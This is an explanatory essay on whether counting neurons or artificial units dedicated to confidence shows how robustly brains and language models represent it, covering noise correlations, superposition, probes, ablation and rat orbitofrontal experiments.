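# Does the number of dedicated units show how robustly a model represents confidence?

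## What is counted and what the count is supposed to show

In research on decisions, confidence is an estimate of whether one's own choice is correct. Neuroscientists look for the activity behind such estimates in the brains of animals. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside artificial neural networks, look for it in language models. These are the systems behind chatbots, and they write text by predicting one token (a word or word fragment) after another. In both fields, a team typically records a few hundred neurons, or a few hundred thousand artificial ones, and reports how many respond to confidence. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) already cited two claims to have found neurons that encode subjective confidence, one from a study of rats and one from a study of monkeys.

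A larger number of units dedicated to confidence might suggest a more robust representation, for two reasons. A single neuron is noisy, and the average of many noisy readings varies less than a single reading, as long as the errors are not all in the same direction. A large group also contains spares, so losing a few units should have little effect. *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* (2016) relates how finely an observer can distinguish stimuli to the number of neurons in the population, their selectivity and their noise.

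Another argument is that if evolution or training assigns units where they are useful, a large number of units for confidence suggests that confidence matters to the system. According to *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021), an efficient code should give more resources, including neurons, to more frequent stimuli. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) offers a version for language models, describing groups of neurons that store the same fact and partly overlap in function. At least one of them has to be active for the model to state the fact correctly, and the overlap is supposed to make the model's knowledge more stable and less prone to error.

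In its strongest form, the inference is that many units for confidence mean less noise, more redundancy and more of the model's capacity devoted to confidence, and therefore a more robust representation. This holds only if the counted units carry confidence itself, rather than something that usually accompanies it, and their errors are at least partly independent. Later parts of the system must also use these units, or their redundancy has no protective effect.

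### Units and how they get their names

A unit is one element whose activity researchers record. In a brain, it is usually a neuron, a cell that sends brief electrical pulses, and its activity is the number of pulses per second. An artificial neuron is a calculation that multiplies inputs by stored weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. Its activity is the resulting number, which a language model recomputes for every token.

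Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, allow any single number computed from the input to count as a unit. This includes the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that engineers train to rewrite a model's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. The engineers choose the size of the dictionary beforehand, so the number of available units depends partly on that choice.

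Researchers have to infer what a neuron represents. In animal experiments they usually run a tuning test, in which they vary the quantity of interest, or estimate it from behaviour, plot the neuron's firing against it, and check whether the firing changes by more than chance would allow. With artificial networks, they often correlate each neuron's activity with some score over many inputs and keep the neurons above a threshold. They can also use another model to interpret the neurons. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. A language model then predicted each neuron's activity from the description alone, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

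All of these methods end by applying a cut-off, which partly determines the count. About 500 of 10,000 neurons unrelated to confidence will pass a test at the usual 5% significance level. *Neurons in the primary visual cortex of freely moving rats encode both sensory and non-sensory task variables* calls a neuron "specialized" in one phase of a task if a single variable's relative contribution to a model of its activity exceeds 0.8. Lowering that cut-off to 0.7 may well produce more specialized neurons from the same recordings.

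A unit that passes such a test is a labelled unit. Calling it dedicated is a much stronger claim, because a dedicated unit represents one variable and little else, and the usual tests do not establish this. Oikarinen and colleagues give a small example. Suppose a network is shown six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and one neuron responds only to the first three. Its proper label is "pet". But a researcher who looks only at the pictures that activate the neuron will find that "animal" fits them all, and will miss that the neuron does not respond to the bear, the monkey or the flamingo. Someone who looks only at pictures of dogs will find the neuron active on every one and may label it "dog". One can catch both mistakes by dividing the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the label by the number that do at least one of these. "Pet"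 then scores 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

An experimenter who varies only the difficulty of a choice could label a neuron a confidence neuron when it actually responds to any prospect of reward. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, warn that at least some apparently selective neurons may respond to several variables but have not been tested enough to show it. Labels can also be loose. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) labels a set of "value neurons" and then uses them to estimate confidence. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) provides a better standard. It tests whether a neuron responds to all and only the inputs that fit its label, and separately tests whether the neuron has any causal role in how the model handles the concept.

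### When no unit has the job to itself

Confidence can be read from a population of neurons even if none of them qualifies as a confidence neuron. In a population of a hundred, fifty might fire slightly faster when the animal is sure and fifty slightly slower, with no single neuron changing enough to pass a tuning test. The count would then be zero, but the total firing of the first fifty minus that of the others would still track confidence well. This is a distributed code, in which a pattern over many units carries the variable and each unit may carry little of it.

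Mixed selectivity is the response of one unit to several variables, as when a neuron fires strongly only if a rat has gone to the left port and is sure of its choice. Vaccari and colleagues expect such neurons to form a continuous spectrum in which few are highly selective for a single feature. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes have general benefits for reliable and efficient representation. If that is right, a shortage of dedicated units is not evidence that a representation is fragile.

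Artificial networks may add a further complication called superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions in the space of possible activity. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a tiny network that has two dimensions for five features. If the features are always present, the network represents the two most important ones on separate axes and drops the rest. If each feature is absent 90% of the time, the network represents all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon, with some interference between them.

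The toy network partly supports both sides. A feature with its own axis was one of the important ones, which favors counting units. But the pentagon holds five features with only two units, so counting units would badly undercount the features. It is unsettled how far this applies to large language models, where Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still classify superposition as a hypothesis.

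### Three things called confidence

The word itself causes as much trouble as the counting. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, define confidence as the probability that a model's own answer is correct, and they take their account of it from neuroscience. Suppose an observer has to say which of two patches is brighter. The true difference is Δ, but noise ε gets in, so the observer has only d = Δ + ε to go on. The sign of d settles the choice. The size of d settles how likely the choice is to be right, written P(correct | d). If the true difference is +1 or −1 equally often, and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, then

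P(correct | d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|d|)).

A reading of 0.5 in either direction makes the choice 73% likely to be right, and a reading of 2 makes it 98% likely.

A confidence signal is activity that can be used to predict whether the system's own choice or answer is correct. Many signals meet this definition to some extent, including the activity of a unit that responds to difficult stimuli, because difficult stimuli cause errors. Kumaran and colleagues therefore hold difficulty fixed and test whether the signal still separates right choices from wrong ones.

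Output uncertainty is a different quantity. It measures how widely a language model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens, usually by their entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p. A model asked for a friendly greeting may put a third of its probability on each of "Hello", "Hi" and "Hey". The entropy is then 1.58 bits, the maximum for three options, even though none of them is wrong. A poor model asked for the capital of Australia may put 95% on Sydney and 5% on Canberra. The entropy is then only 0.29 bits, even though the most likely answer is wrong. With two options, the entropy depends only on the probability of the more likely one, which is one reason people confuse output uncertainty with confidence.

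A unit may also respond to language about certainty, such as the hedge in "It will probably rain in Leeds", even when someone else wrote the text and whatever the model's chances of answering a question correctly. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses prompts that call for a score from 0 to 100 based only on a sentence's tone, with no outside knowledge allowed. "The capital of Australia is definitely Sydney" should score very high on that scale, although it is false. To avoid confusing the two, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) checks that none of the answers in its data contain words such as "maybe" or "perhaps". A model that writes "I am 80% confident" is a borderline case, because the sentence is language about certainty but also reports a chance of being right, which one can check against the answers. Some of the autoencoder features that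 look most like confidence may respond only to the language.

### Reading a signal and disturbing it

The standard tool for reading a variable from many units is the linear probe, a weighted sum of their activities that researchers fit to labelled examples. If two neurons have activities of 3 and 1 and weights of 0.5 and −1, the sum is 0.5, and the researchers might take any positive sum to predict a right answer. A probe with enough weights can fit chance patterns in the data, so Barez and colleagues recommend training the same kind of probe on random labels and measuring how much better the real one does.

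AUROC is the usual measure of how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs, and the right answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

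Neither tool shows whether the system uses the information the probe decodes. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress that a probe measures only whether a concept can be decoded, and that it takes an intervention to find out how changing the concept's representation affects the output.

The simplest intervention is ablation, which means silencing units, or fixing them at their average activity, to see what changes. A researcher might hold twenty labelled neurons at their average, ask the model the same thousand questions again, and compare the results. If confidence gets worse, either the neurons mattered or the damage was general, so ablating twenty random neurons makes a good comparison. If nothing changes, the neurons may have been irrelevant, or they may have been redundant because other units perform the same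 function. Barez and colleagues caution that unchanged behaviour does not show that the erased information was unused. A defender of counts can therefore take the null result as proof of robustness, while a critic takes it as proof that the label was wrong. Ablating progressively larger groups helps to distinguish the two explanations, since redundancy should eventually run out.

### Five senses of "robust"

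"Robust" covers at least five properties, and a system can have some of them without the others.

| Property | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of readout | Fit a probe or take a score, and compute its AUROC for right against wrong answers on fresh examples |
| Calibration | Group answers by stated probability and compare each group with its actual share of right answers |
| Resistance to damage | Ablate units, or add noise to them, and track how fast the readout or the behaviour declines |
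| Transfer to new tasks | Fit the readout on one task and test it, unchanged, on another |
| Use by the system itself | Change the signal and see whether the system's own decisions follow, such as whether it declines to answer |

A count of dedicated units is most directly relevant to resistance to damage. If fifty neurons carry the same signal and the rest of the system reads them all, losing five should matter less than it would in a group of six. Having more neurons may also make the readout more accurate through averaging, though the gain depends on how correlated their errors are.

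Calibration depends instead on how activity translates into a probability. If a thousand neurons all overstate the chance of success, the resulting estimate will be reliably too high. Halving every score in the AUROC example preserves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, but destroys any calibration the scores had.

A count from a single task is almost no evidence that the units track confidence in other tasks, because they were selected using that task. It would be stronger evidence if the same units passed the test in several unrelated tasks. Correlations, however many, can't establish that the model uses the signal. That requires altering the signal and observing a decision. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which researchers altered a model's activity just before it answered and observed whether it abstained.

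To judge what a count shows, in rat cortex or in a language model, we therefore need to know what the researchers counted and how the total depended on the test, the threshold, the number of units recorded and the dictionary they chose. We also need to know how well they could decode confidence from the counted units and from the uncounted ones, and what happened when they disturbed the units.

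## How a count and the information in a population come apart

Suppose a researcher has found N units that all respond to confidence in the same way, each slightly more active before a right answer than before a wrong one. The standard measure of how well someone could tell right answers from wrong ones by reading all N units together is d' (pronounced "d-prime"). It is the distance between the average readings for right and wrong answers, divided by the standard deviation of the readings around each average. At a d' of 0 the readings for right and wrong answers overlap completely, and at 3 they barely overlap.

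In a brain, noise is the variation in firing across repeats of the same stimulus. An artificial network usually produces the same activity every time it gets the same input, so noise there has to mean variation among inputs. For example, the units also respond to whether a right answer is about rivers or tax law. The arithmetic is the same for both kinds of noise.

### The arithmetic of a pool

Let δ be the d' of a single unit, and measure activity so that each unit's noise has a standard deviation of 1. Each unit's activity is then δ higher, on average, before a right answer than before a wrong one. The average activity of all N units differs by the same δ, so pooling helps only by reducing the noise.

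If the units' errors are independent, the variance of the average is 1/N. If every pair of units has a noise correlation of ρ, meaning that their random fluctuations tend to rise and fall together, the variance is larger. Abbott and Dayan (1999), in *The Effect of Correlated Variability on the Accuracy of a Population Code*, give it as (1/N)·(1 + (N − 1)ρ). Dividing the signal by the square root of this variance gives

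d' = δ·√(N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)).

When ρ = 0, this is δ√N, which grows without limit as N increases. With any positive ρ, it levels off at δ/√ρ. The fraction under the root is the number of independent units that would carry the same information, and it cannot exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, a million units carry about as much information as ten independent ones.

The AUROC is the chance that a random right reading is higher than a random wrong one. If the readings follow bell curves of equal width, the difference between the two has a mean of d' and a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is therefore Φ(d'/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

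Now compare three populations, using a single-unit AUROC of 0.6 as the threshold for labelling a unit.

| Population | δ of one unit | ρ | Labelled units | d' of the pool | AUROC of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 correlated units | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| 16 independent units | 0.5 | 0 | 16 | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| 4,096 weak independent units | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 0.99 |

The ranking by count is the reverse of the ranking by accuracy. A unit with a δ of 0.5 has an AUROC of 0.64, which is enough to justify calling it dedicated. But the thousand correlated units together carry only as much information as 9.9 independent ones, so sixteen independent units are more accurate. The first hundred correlated units reach a d' of 1.51, and the other nine hundred add only 0.06.

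Each of the 4,096 weak units has a true AUROC of 0.514, barely above chance, so none would pass in a long experiment. With only 100 right and 100 wrong trials, though, a measured AUROC typically differs from its true value by about 0.04, so about 70 of the weak units would pass by luck. With a thousand trials of each kind, practically none would. A researcher could therefore report 70 confidence units or none from the same population, depending on the number of trials.

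The weak population does this well only because its noise is independent. If its units shared noise at ρ = 0.1, its d' would fall from 3.2 to 0.16 and its AUROC to 0.54. Even a correlation of 0.001, which would be hard to detect in any single pair of units, would lower d' to 1.42 and AUROC to 0.84. So a large distributed code isn't automatically better than a small set of dedicated units. In this calculation, which one does better depends on how strong the units are and what noise they share, and a count measures neither.

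### Which correlations do the damage

Noise correlations became a serious topic in neuroscience because of a puzzle. Single neurons in monkey visual cortex can be about as sensitive to small changes in a stimulus as a trained observer. If the brain can average over thousands of such neurons, the observer should be far more sensitive than any one of them. In *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994) recorded pairs of neurons simultaneously during repeated presentations of a stimulus and found an average correlation of 0.12. According to the formula, even this small correlation limits an infinite pool to 2.9 times the sensitivity of a single neuron. Abbott and Dayan report that estimates of 0.1 to 0.2 from MT, a motion-sensitive area, led to the suggestion that adding neurons beyond about 100 does not improve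 a population's accuracy.

Abbott and Dayan disputed this conclusion. The formula assumes that all the units have the same tuning and that whatever reads them takes an average. If half of the thousand correlated units instead become more active with confidence and half become less active, subtracting the falling half from the rising half cancels the shared noise and keeps the signal. With the same δ of 0.5 and the same correlation of 0.1 between all pairs, the pool's d' is then δ·√(N / (1 − ρ)), or 16.7, which is practically perfect. The pool with uniform tuning was mediocre, even though it had the same number of equally good units with the same correlations.

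Abbott and Dayan calculated the Fisher information, which sets the limit on how accurately any unbiased readout can estimate a variable. For the simple kinds of noise they studied, it normally keeps growing in proportion to the number of neurons, provided that the neurons differ in their tuning and the readout uses those differences. The exception is a population in which all the neurons depend on the variable in the same way. A researcher who counts only the units that become more active with confidence is selecting for similar tuning, so the counted units are closer to this exception than the full population is.

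The noise that sets a hard limit is rather specific. *Information-limiting correlations* (2014) calls the culprits differential correlations. These are proportional to the product of two neurons' tuning slopes, so the noise pushes the whole population in the direction in which a real change in the variable would push it. No readout can tell the two apart. If I₀ is the information the population would hold without this noise, and ε is the strength of the noise, the information it does hold is

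I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀),

which can't exceed 1/ε. The pooling formula is a special case, with ε = ρ/δ². The paper also warns that differential correlations are probably very small and buried under harmless ones, so an average pairwise correlation like the 0.12 in monkeys doesn't settle how much a population can hold.

Such noise can come from a population's input. Cortical neurons receive their signals from a smaller population, and *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* points out that they must inherit its noise too. The same reasoning applies to confidence. If an animal misjudges a stimulus early in processing, a thousand confidence neurons at a later stage may all receive that error, and reading out more of them won't correct it.

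Some evidence from monkeys suggests that neurons that are more informative individually can form a less informative population. *A neural basis for the spatial suppression of visual motion perception* compares MT neurons whose responses weaken when a moving pattern gets large with MT neurons whose responses don't. For large patterns, the unsuppressed neurons were more informative individually, but correlations limited their information more as a group. The evidence that the two groups differed in differential correlations was only suggestive (P = 0.08).

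Researchers still disagree about whether information in cortex stops growing as neurons are added. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, recorded 273 to 386 neurons at once in the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice that watched drifting stripes. To measure how shared noise affected information, they shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which keeps every neuron's tuning but removes the noise correlations between neurons. Information grew linearly with the number of neurons in the shuffled data, but in the unshuffled data each additional neuron contributed less than the one before. Extrapolating the unshuffled curve, they predicted that tens of thousands of neurons would hold 95% of the information about the direction of movement, in an area that has hundreds of thousands.

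Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, analyse much larger recordings, of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice, and reach a different conclusion. They also find that information grows more slowly than the number of neurons, but they see no ceiling. In one mouse it grew roughly as N^0.52, so doubling the population would raise d' by about 20%, against 41% with independent noise. When they applied an earlier team's method to simulated data that had no ceiling, the method still produced one. Their analysis seems the stronger of the two, although it also has to extrapolate beyond the neurons recorded. On either account the population is highly redundant, so ten times as many neurons carry much less than ten times as much information.

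### Labels that add nothing, and units that add without a label

Moosavi and colleagues also calculate how much information one more neuron adds to a population. Their result implies that an extra unit can raise the count without adding any information about confidence. For example, suppose one unit has a δ of 1 and a second has a δ of 0.5, with a noise correlation of 0.5 between them. The second unit passes the 0.6 threshold, so including it raises the count from one to two. But the best possible d' for the pair is still exactly 1, because the first unit already carries everything the second carries about confidence.

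If the second unit instead doesn't respond to confidence but has a noise correlation of 0.8 with the first, it fails every tuning test and the count stays at one. But d' rises to 1/√(1 − 0.8²), or 1.67, because the second unit's activity tracks the first one's noise, and subtracting a suitable share of that activity removes some of that noise.

For this reason Kafashan and colleagues kept the untuned neurons in their analysis, on average 34% of those recorded. They also looked for an especially informative subset. About 30% of the neurons carried 90% of the recorded information for telling apart one pair of directions, but the same neurons carried only about 55% for a neighbouring pair, even though the two tasks are very similar.

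A population can also hold more information than the animal uses. *High precision coding in visual cortex*, a seminar abstract by Stringer, reports that the activity of about 20,000 V1 neurons was enough to distinguish orientations 0.34 degrees apart, nearly 100 times finer than mice have managed in other behavioural experiments.

### Deleting units at random

Redundancy does protect against the loss of units. To see this, we can delete units at random from the correlated and weak populations in the table above, and from a third design in which a single dedicated unit has a d' of 2.0.

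| Design | d' intact | Half deleted | Nine tenths deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dedicated unit | 2.0 | 2.0 or 0, with equal odds | 2.0 one time in ten, otherwise 0 |
| 1,000 correlated near-copies | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.51 |
| 4,096 weak independent units | 3.2 | 2.26 | 1.01 |

If units are removed at random, the single-unit code keeps all its information or loses all of it, depending on whether that unit is removed. The near-copies lose almost nothing when half of them are removed, so the intuition behind counting is right in their case. The distributed code's d' is proportional to √N, so losing half its units divides d' by √2. Its AUROC is then still higher than that of the near-copies (0.95 against 0.87), and falls below theirs only when about three quarters of the units are gone.

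The near-copies can lose 500 units without losing accuracy because the last 500 added none. In the extreme case of exact copies, where the correlation is 1, the pool's d' is δ whether there are two copies or two thousand, so deleting all but one would have no effect. Someone who ablates half of a set of labelled units and sees no change may take this as a sign of a strong representation, but a weak signal repeated many times would give the same result.

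The protection also covers only damage that strikes the copies independently. If a single upstream unit feeds all thousand, deleting it silences them all. How units are deleted also affects calibration. Silencing half the units in a sum halves the difference between the sum's averages for right and wrong answers, and shifts both averages. The ranking of answers may stay the same, but a threshold that the rest of the system learned before the damage will now be in the wrong place. Fixing the lost units at their average activity avoids the shift, but the difference still shrinks.

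### Many features in the same units

Superposition produces something close to the population of weak units in artificial networks, so the example is less contrived than it may look. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the basic argument. If a layer has more features than neurons, the features can't each have their own neuron, so some neurons must respond to several features.

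The toy network of Elhage and colleagues is trained to compress a list of features into a smaller number of neurons and then rebuild the list, with a larger penalty for errors on important features. It fits five features into two dimensions as a pentagon, but when the features are a little less rare, each absent 80% of the time, it keeps only four, as two opposed pairs. The members of a pair share an axis, one pointing in the positive direction and one in the negative, which works because they are rarely present together.

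Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, a readout along its own direction gives 1, along either neighbour's direction 0.31, and along either of the other two −0.81. Setting negative values to zero removes the −0.81s. The 0.31s remain as interference caused by the sharing, and they falsely indicate that the neighbouring features are present. The network can suppress them only by subtracting a constant from every reading, including the true one.

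The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 1/64 for d = 4,096. If K other features are active at strength 1, their overlaps with the direction being read are as often positive as negative, so they add up like a random walk, to about √(K/d). With K = 100 and d = 4,096, this interference is about 0.16, so a feature of strength 1 stands out easily, with a d' of 6.4.

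In a single neuron of this layer, the feature changes activity by only about 1/64, while the hundred other features together make it vary by about 10/64. The neuron's own δ is therefore about 0.1 and its AUROC about 0.53, so a typical neuron fails the test. Multiplying 0.1 by √4,096, as the pooling formula prescribes for independent noise, gives 6.4 again, so superposition is in effect a code of thousands of weak units.

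The interference averages out only if the other active features vary independently from one input to the next, which is again an assumption. If a feature that overlaps with confidence, such as one for obscure place names, tends to be active whenever the model is wrong, it contributes a steady bias, which extra dimensions reduce only by making the overlap smaller. Interference also grows with the number of active features. With K = 1,000, it rises to 0.49 and d' falls to about 2. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes representing a feature from making it accessible to a linear readout, and finds that a layer can do both for exponentially many features when only a few are active at a time.

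In some parts of a network, the number of dedicated units depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can transform the coordinates of a word embedding (the list of numbers by which a language model represents a word) and undo the transformation in the weights that come next. The model behaves exactly as before, but a confidence direction that lay along one coordinate may now be spread over all of them, so the count of coordinates labelled as confidence units could drop from one to zero. The count is less arbitrary for neurons that pass through a nonlinear function, because the function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons.

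Brains may do something similar. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) scored single neurons, and directions that combine several neurons, by how similar the images that most strongly excite them are. In a layer of 256 neurons from an image classifier, the directions scored higher than the neurons. The result largely held in three sets of recordings from visual areas of the brain. This is good evidence that single neurons are often the wrong units to study, but weaker evidence for superposition, since directions could be misaligned with the neurons even if there were no more features than neurons.

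### How much superposition is there?

In a trained network, unlike a toy one, the features aren't known in advance and have to be estimated before they can be counted. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimates them with a sparse autoencoder. The method adds up each autoencoder feature's activity over many inputs, divides by the total for all features to get its share, and computes the entropy H of the shares with natural logarithms. The effective number of features is F = e^H. Three features with shares of 50%, 25% and 25% count as 2.83, a little under three because the shares are unequal. Dividing F by the number of neurons N gives the degree of superposition, ψ. A value of 1 means the neurons could just about hold the features without interference. The pentagon's five features in two neurons give 2.5.

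In toy models, where the true answer is known, the measure ψ had a correlation of 0.94 with it. Networks trained on small algorithmic tasks had ψ values of about 1 or less. Dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons to stop a network from depending on any one of them, lowered ψ. Bereska and colleagues suggest that dropout reduces the network's usable capacity, leaving room for fewer features, rather than encouraging spare copies as one might have expected.

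They then tested a popular idea about another kind of robustness, namely that superposition makes classifiers vulnerable to small, deliberate changes in the input. If so, training against such attacks should reduce superposition. The effective number of features did fall as networks became more robust when tasks were harder or capacity was tighter, but it rose when tasks were simple and networks had capacity to spare. So even a careful count of features has no fixed relation to this kind of robustness, and the count includes everything the layer represents, of which confidence is at most one item.

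The degree of superposition in large models is still largely unmeasured. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), one must distinguish the number of features a layer can represent, the number a readout can recover together, the number the network can compute with, and the size of the autoencoder's dictionary. The survey found no report, for any trained network, of how many features can be recovered per dimension given a stated list of features and error tolerance. In one suggestive result it cites, removing a single neuron that tracks the context of a text increased prediction error by 8% in a language model with 70 million parameters, and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model depended much less on that neuron, but this result alone can't show whether it had spare copies of the neuron or a more distributed code.

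### Confidence with no confidence units

The units discussed so far respond to confidence, even if only weakly. A population can also carry information about confidence as a by-product of representing something else. Ma, Beck and colleagues (2006) developed this idea in their theory of probabilistic population codes.

In a simple model, each neuron fires at random, at a rate that is highest when a line is near the neuron's preferred orientation. Each spike can then be treated as an estimate that the line has that orientation. If a single estimate is typically off by w degrees and the errors are independent, the average of n estimates is off by about w/√n. The average is the best guess about the line's orientation, and its reliability depends on the total number of spikes. With w = 20 degrees, the uncertainty is 10 degrees for 4 spikes and 2 degrees for 100. If the average is 4 degrees clockwise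 of vertical and an animal has to choose between clockwise and anticlockwise, its chance of being right is about 66% with 4 spikes and about 98% with 100.

No neuron in this population is dedicated to confidence. Each one responds to orientation, and their total firing represents confidence. This makes some calculations easy. The brain can combine two independent views of the same line, one worth 25 spikes and the other 75, by adding the activity of matching neurons. The resulting 100 spikes represent the correct, smaller uncertainty. *The Redemption of Noise* (Echeveste and Lengyel, 2018) stresses that this makes neural variability part of the code rather than a nuisance.

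The number of neurons labeled "confidence" can change with the design of the experiment, even when the neurons and the information are the same. If the experimenter keeps the line's orientation fixed and varies only its contrast, almost every neuron that prefers that orientation will fire more on the easy trials and may get the label. If the orientation also varies at random, most of a neuron's firing depends on whether the line matches the neuron's preferred orientation, and few neurons or none will get the label.

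Shared noise can distort the total without changing the best guess. If a burst of alertness increased the whole population's firing by half, including its errors, the average vote would stay the same but the total would rise by half. Any confidence the animal based on the total would rise too. Confidence can therefore become less reliable while choices remain as good as before.

Bays (2016), in *A signature of neural coding at human perceptual limits*, compared such a model with human behaviour. Eight people saw a faint striped patch for a tenth of a second, turned a bar to match its orientation, and rated their confidence on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%. Bays fitted the model to their errors, without using the confidence ratings, and then split the simulated trials into a half with more spikes and a half with fewer. The difference in precision between the halves could account for the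 difference between people's high-confidence and low-confidence responses. The experiment recorded no neurons, so it is evidence that a total spike count could signal confidence, but much weaker evidence that the brain uses one.

Other theories link uncertainty to the variability of neural activity. Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2020), in *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, propose that the average strength of responses in visual cortex encodes the stimulus, while fluctuations in how strongly neurons respond encode the uncertainty about it. They found that these fluctuations varied with uncertainty in two visual areas of macaques. Orbán, Berkes and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*, propose that changing activity represents a series of samples from the range of plausible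 interpretations, so a more uncertain percept produces more variable activity. A tuning test that compares average firing rates could miss either kind of uncertainty signal.

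## Rat orbitofrontal cortex: neurons that look dedicated to confidence

The orbitofrontal cortex is a region at the front of the brain that helps animals predict the outcomes of their choices. In 2008 a team that included Adam Kepecs and Zachary Mainen reported that neurons there track how sure a rat is of a decision it has just made. Later experiments, several by Kepecs and his collaborators, found that single neurons tracked confidence whether the rat had smelled or heard the evidence, and that their activity predicted what the rat did next. Silencing the region weakened the behaviour that reflected the rat's confidence without making its choices less accurate. These findings are probably the best biological evidence for units dedicated to confidence.

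### How a rat shows that it is sure

A rat can't report its confidence in words, so experimenters have to make it bet. In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) trained ten rats on an odour task the group had used before. The rat pokes its snout into a central port and smells a mixture of two mirror-image forms of the same chemical. If form A makes up more than half of the mixture, the rat will find water at the left port, and if it makes up less than half, at the right. An 80:20 mixture is easy, a 56:44 mixture is hard, and with a 50:50 mixture the correct side is random.

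After choosing, the rat bets on its choice by waiting for water. If the choice was correct, water arrives after an unpredictable delay of between half a second and eight seconds, usually short. If it was wrong, no water comes, and the rat eventually gives up and starts a new trial. On 10–15% of trials, the experimenters withhold the water after a correct choice to see how long the rat will wait. In the 2008 version of the task, the rat could only stay or restart. In this version, the length of the wait gives a graded measure of confidence, and the experimenters can score the choice behind each measured wait as right or wrong.

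Lak and colleagues worked out how long an ideal rat should wait. The rat has a noisy reading, m′, of the percentage of form A, and it chooses left if m′ is above 50. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, its confidence is

C = Φ(|m′ − 50| / σ),

where Φ(x) is again the share of a standard bell curve below x. As time passes without water, the rat should increasingly suspect that it chose wrongly. It should leave when the chance of water in the next moment falls to k, the average rate of reward it could earn by moving on. If the delays follow an exponential distribution with time constant τ, the best waiting time is

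τ · ln[ (C / (1 − C)) · ((1 − kτ) / (kτ)) ].

In the experiment, τ was 1.5 seconds. If k is one reward every ten seconds and we ignore the half-second minimum delay, a rat that is 65% sure should wait about 3.5 seconds, and a rat that is 98% sure should wait about 8.4 seconds.

The model also predicts a pattern that helps distinguish confidence from the difficulty of the odour. The reading's distance from the 50% boundary determines confidence. If σ is 15 percentage points, the average distance is as follows.

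| Mixture | Share of wrong choices | Average distance, correct choices | Average distance, wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 50% | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 56:44 | 34% | 14.4 | 10.0 |
| 80:20 | 2.3% | 30.8 | 5.6 |

As the mixture gets easier, confidence rises on correct trials and falls on wrong ones. A rat gets an easy mixture wrong only when noise pushes its reading of the mixture across the boundary, usually by a small amount, so its confidence is low. A signal that depended only on the mixture's difficulty would be the same for right and wrong choices.

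The rats' waiting times showed this pattern. Accuracy rose from chance for the shortest waits to nearly perfect for the longest. In all ten rats, longer waits also went with higher accuracy within mixtures of intermediate difficulty, so the waits reflected the individual choice as well as the odour. They weren't a pure measure of confidence, because in seven of the ten rats they also depended on whether the previous choice had been correct.

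Costa (2014), in *Neural and behavioral correlates of decision confidence*, offered rats more water at one port than at the other for blocks of trials. The rats chose the richer port more often, but they waited no longer there. This is good evidence that the wait isn't just a measure of how much water the rat expects. The result also fits slightly poorly with the theory of ideal waiting, since a larger reward should justify a longer wait. To explain it, Costa proposed that two estimates of confidence, one biased by reward and one unbiased, together determine the wait.

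### What the neurons follow

The neurons reported in 2008 fired after the rat had chosen and before it learned the outcome. According to Medical Xpress (2008), they fired much more strongly in difficult tests than in easy ones, and Mainen said that confidence explained the firing better than the several alternatives the team had tested. The team compared the firing with the predictions of models of confidence like the one above, which is a much stricter test than checking whether the firing correlates with difficulty.

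*Adaptive neurons compute confidence in a decision network* notes that activity in the rat orbitofrontal cortex can either rise or fall as confidence increases. Counting only the neurons that fire more after hard choices will therefore underestimate how many carry the confidence signal. Having both types of response may also help the rat's brain cancel noise shared across neurons.

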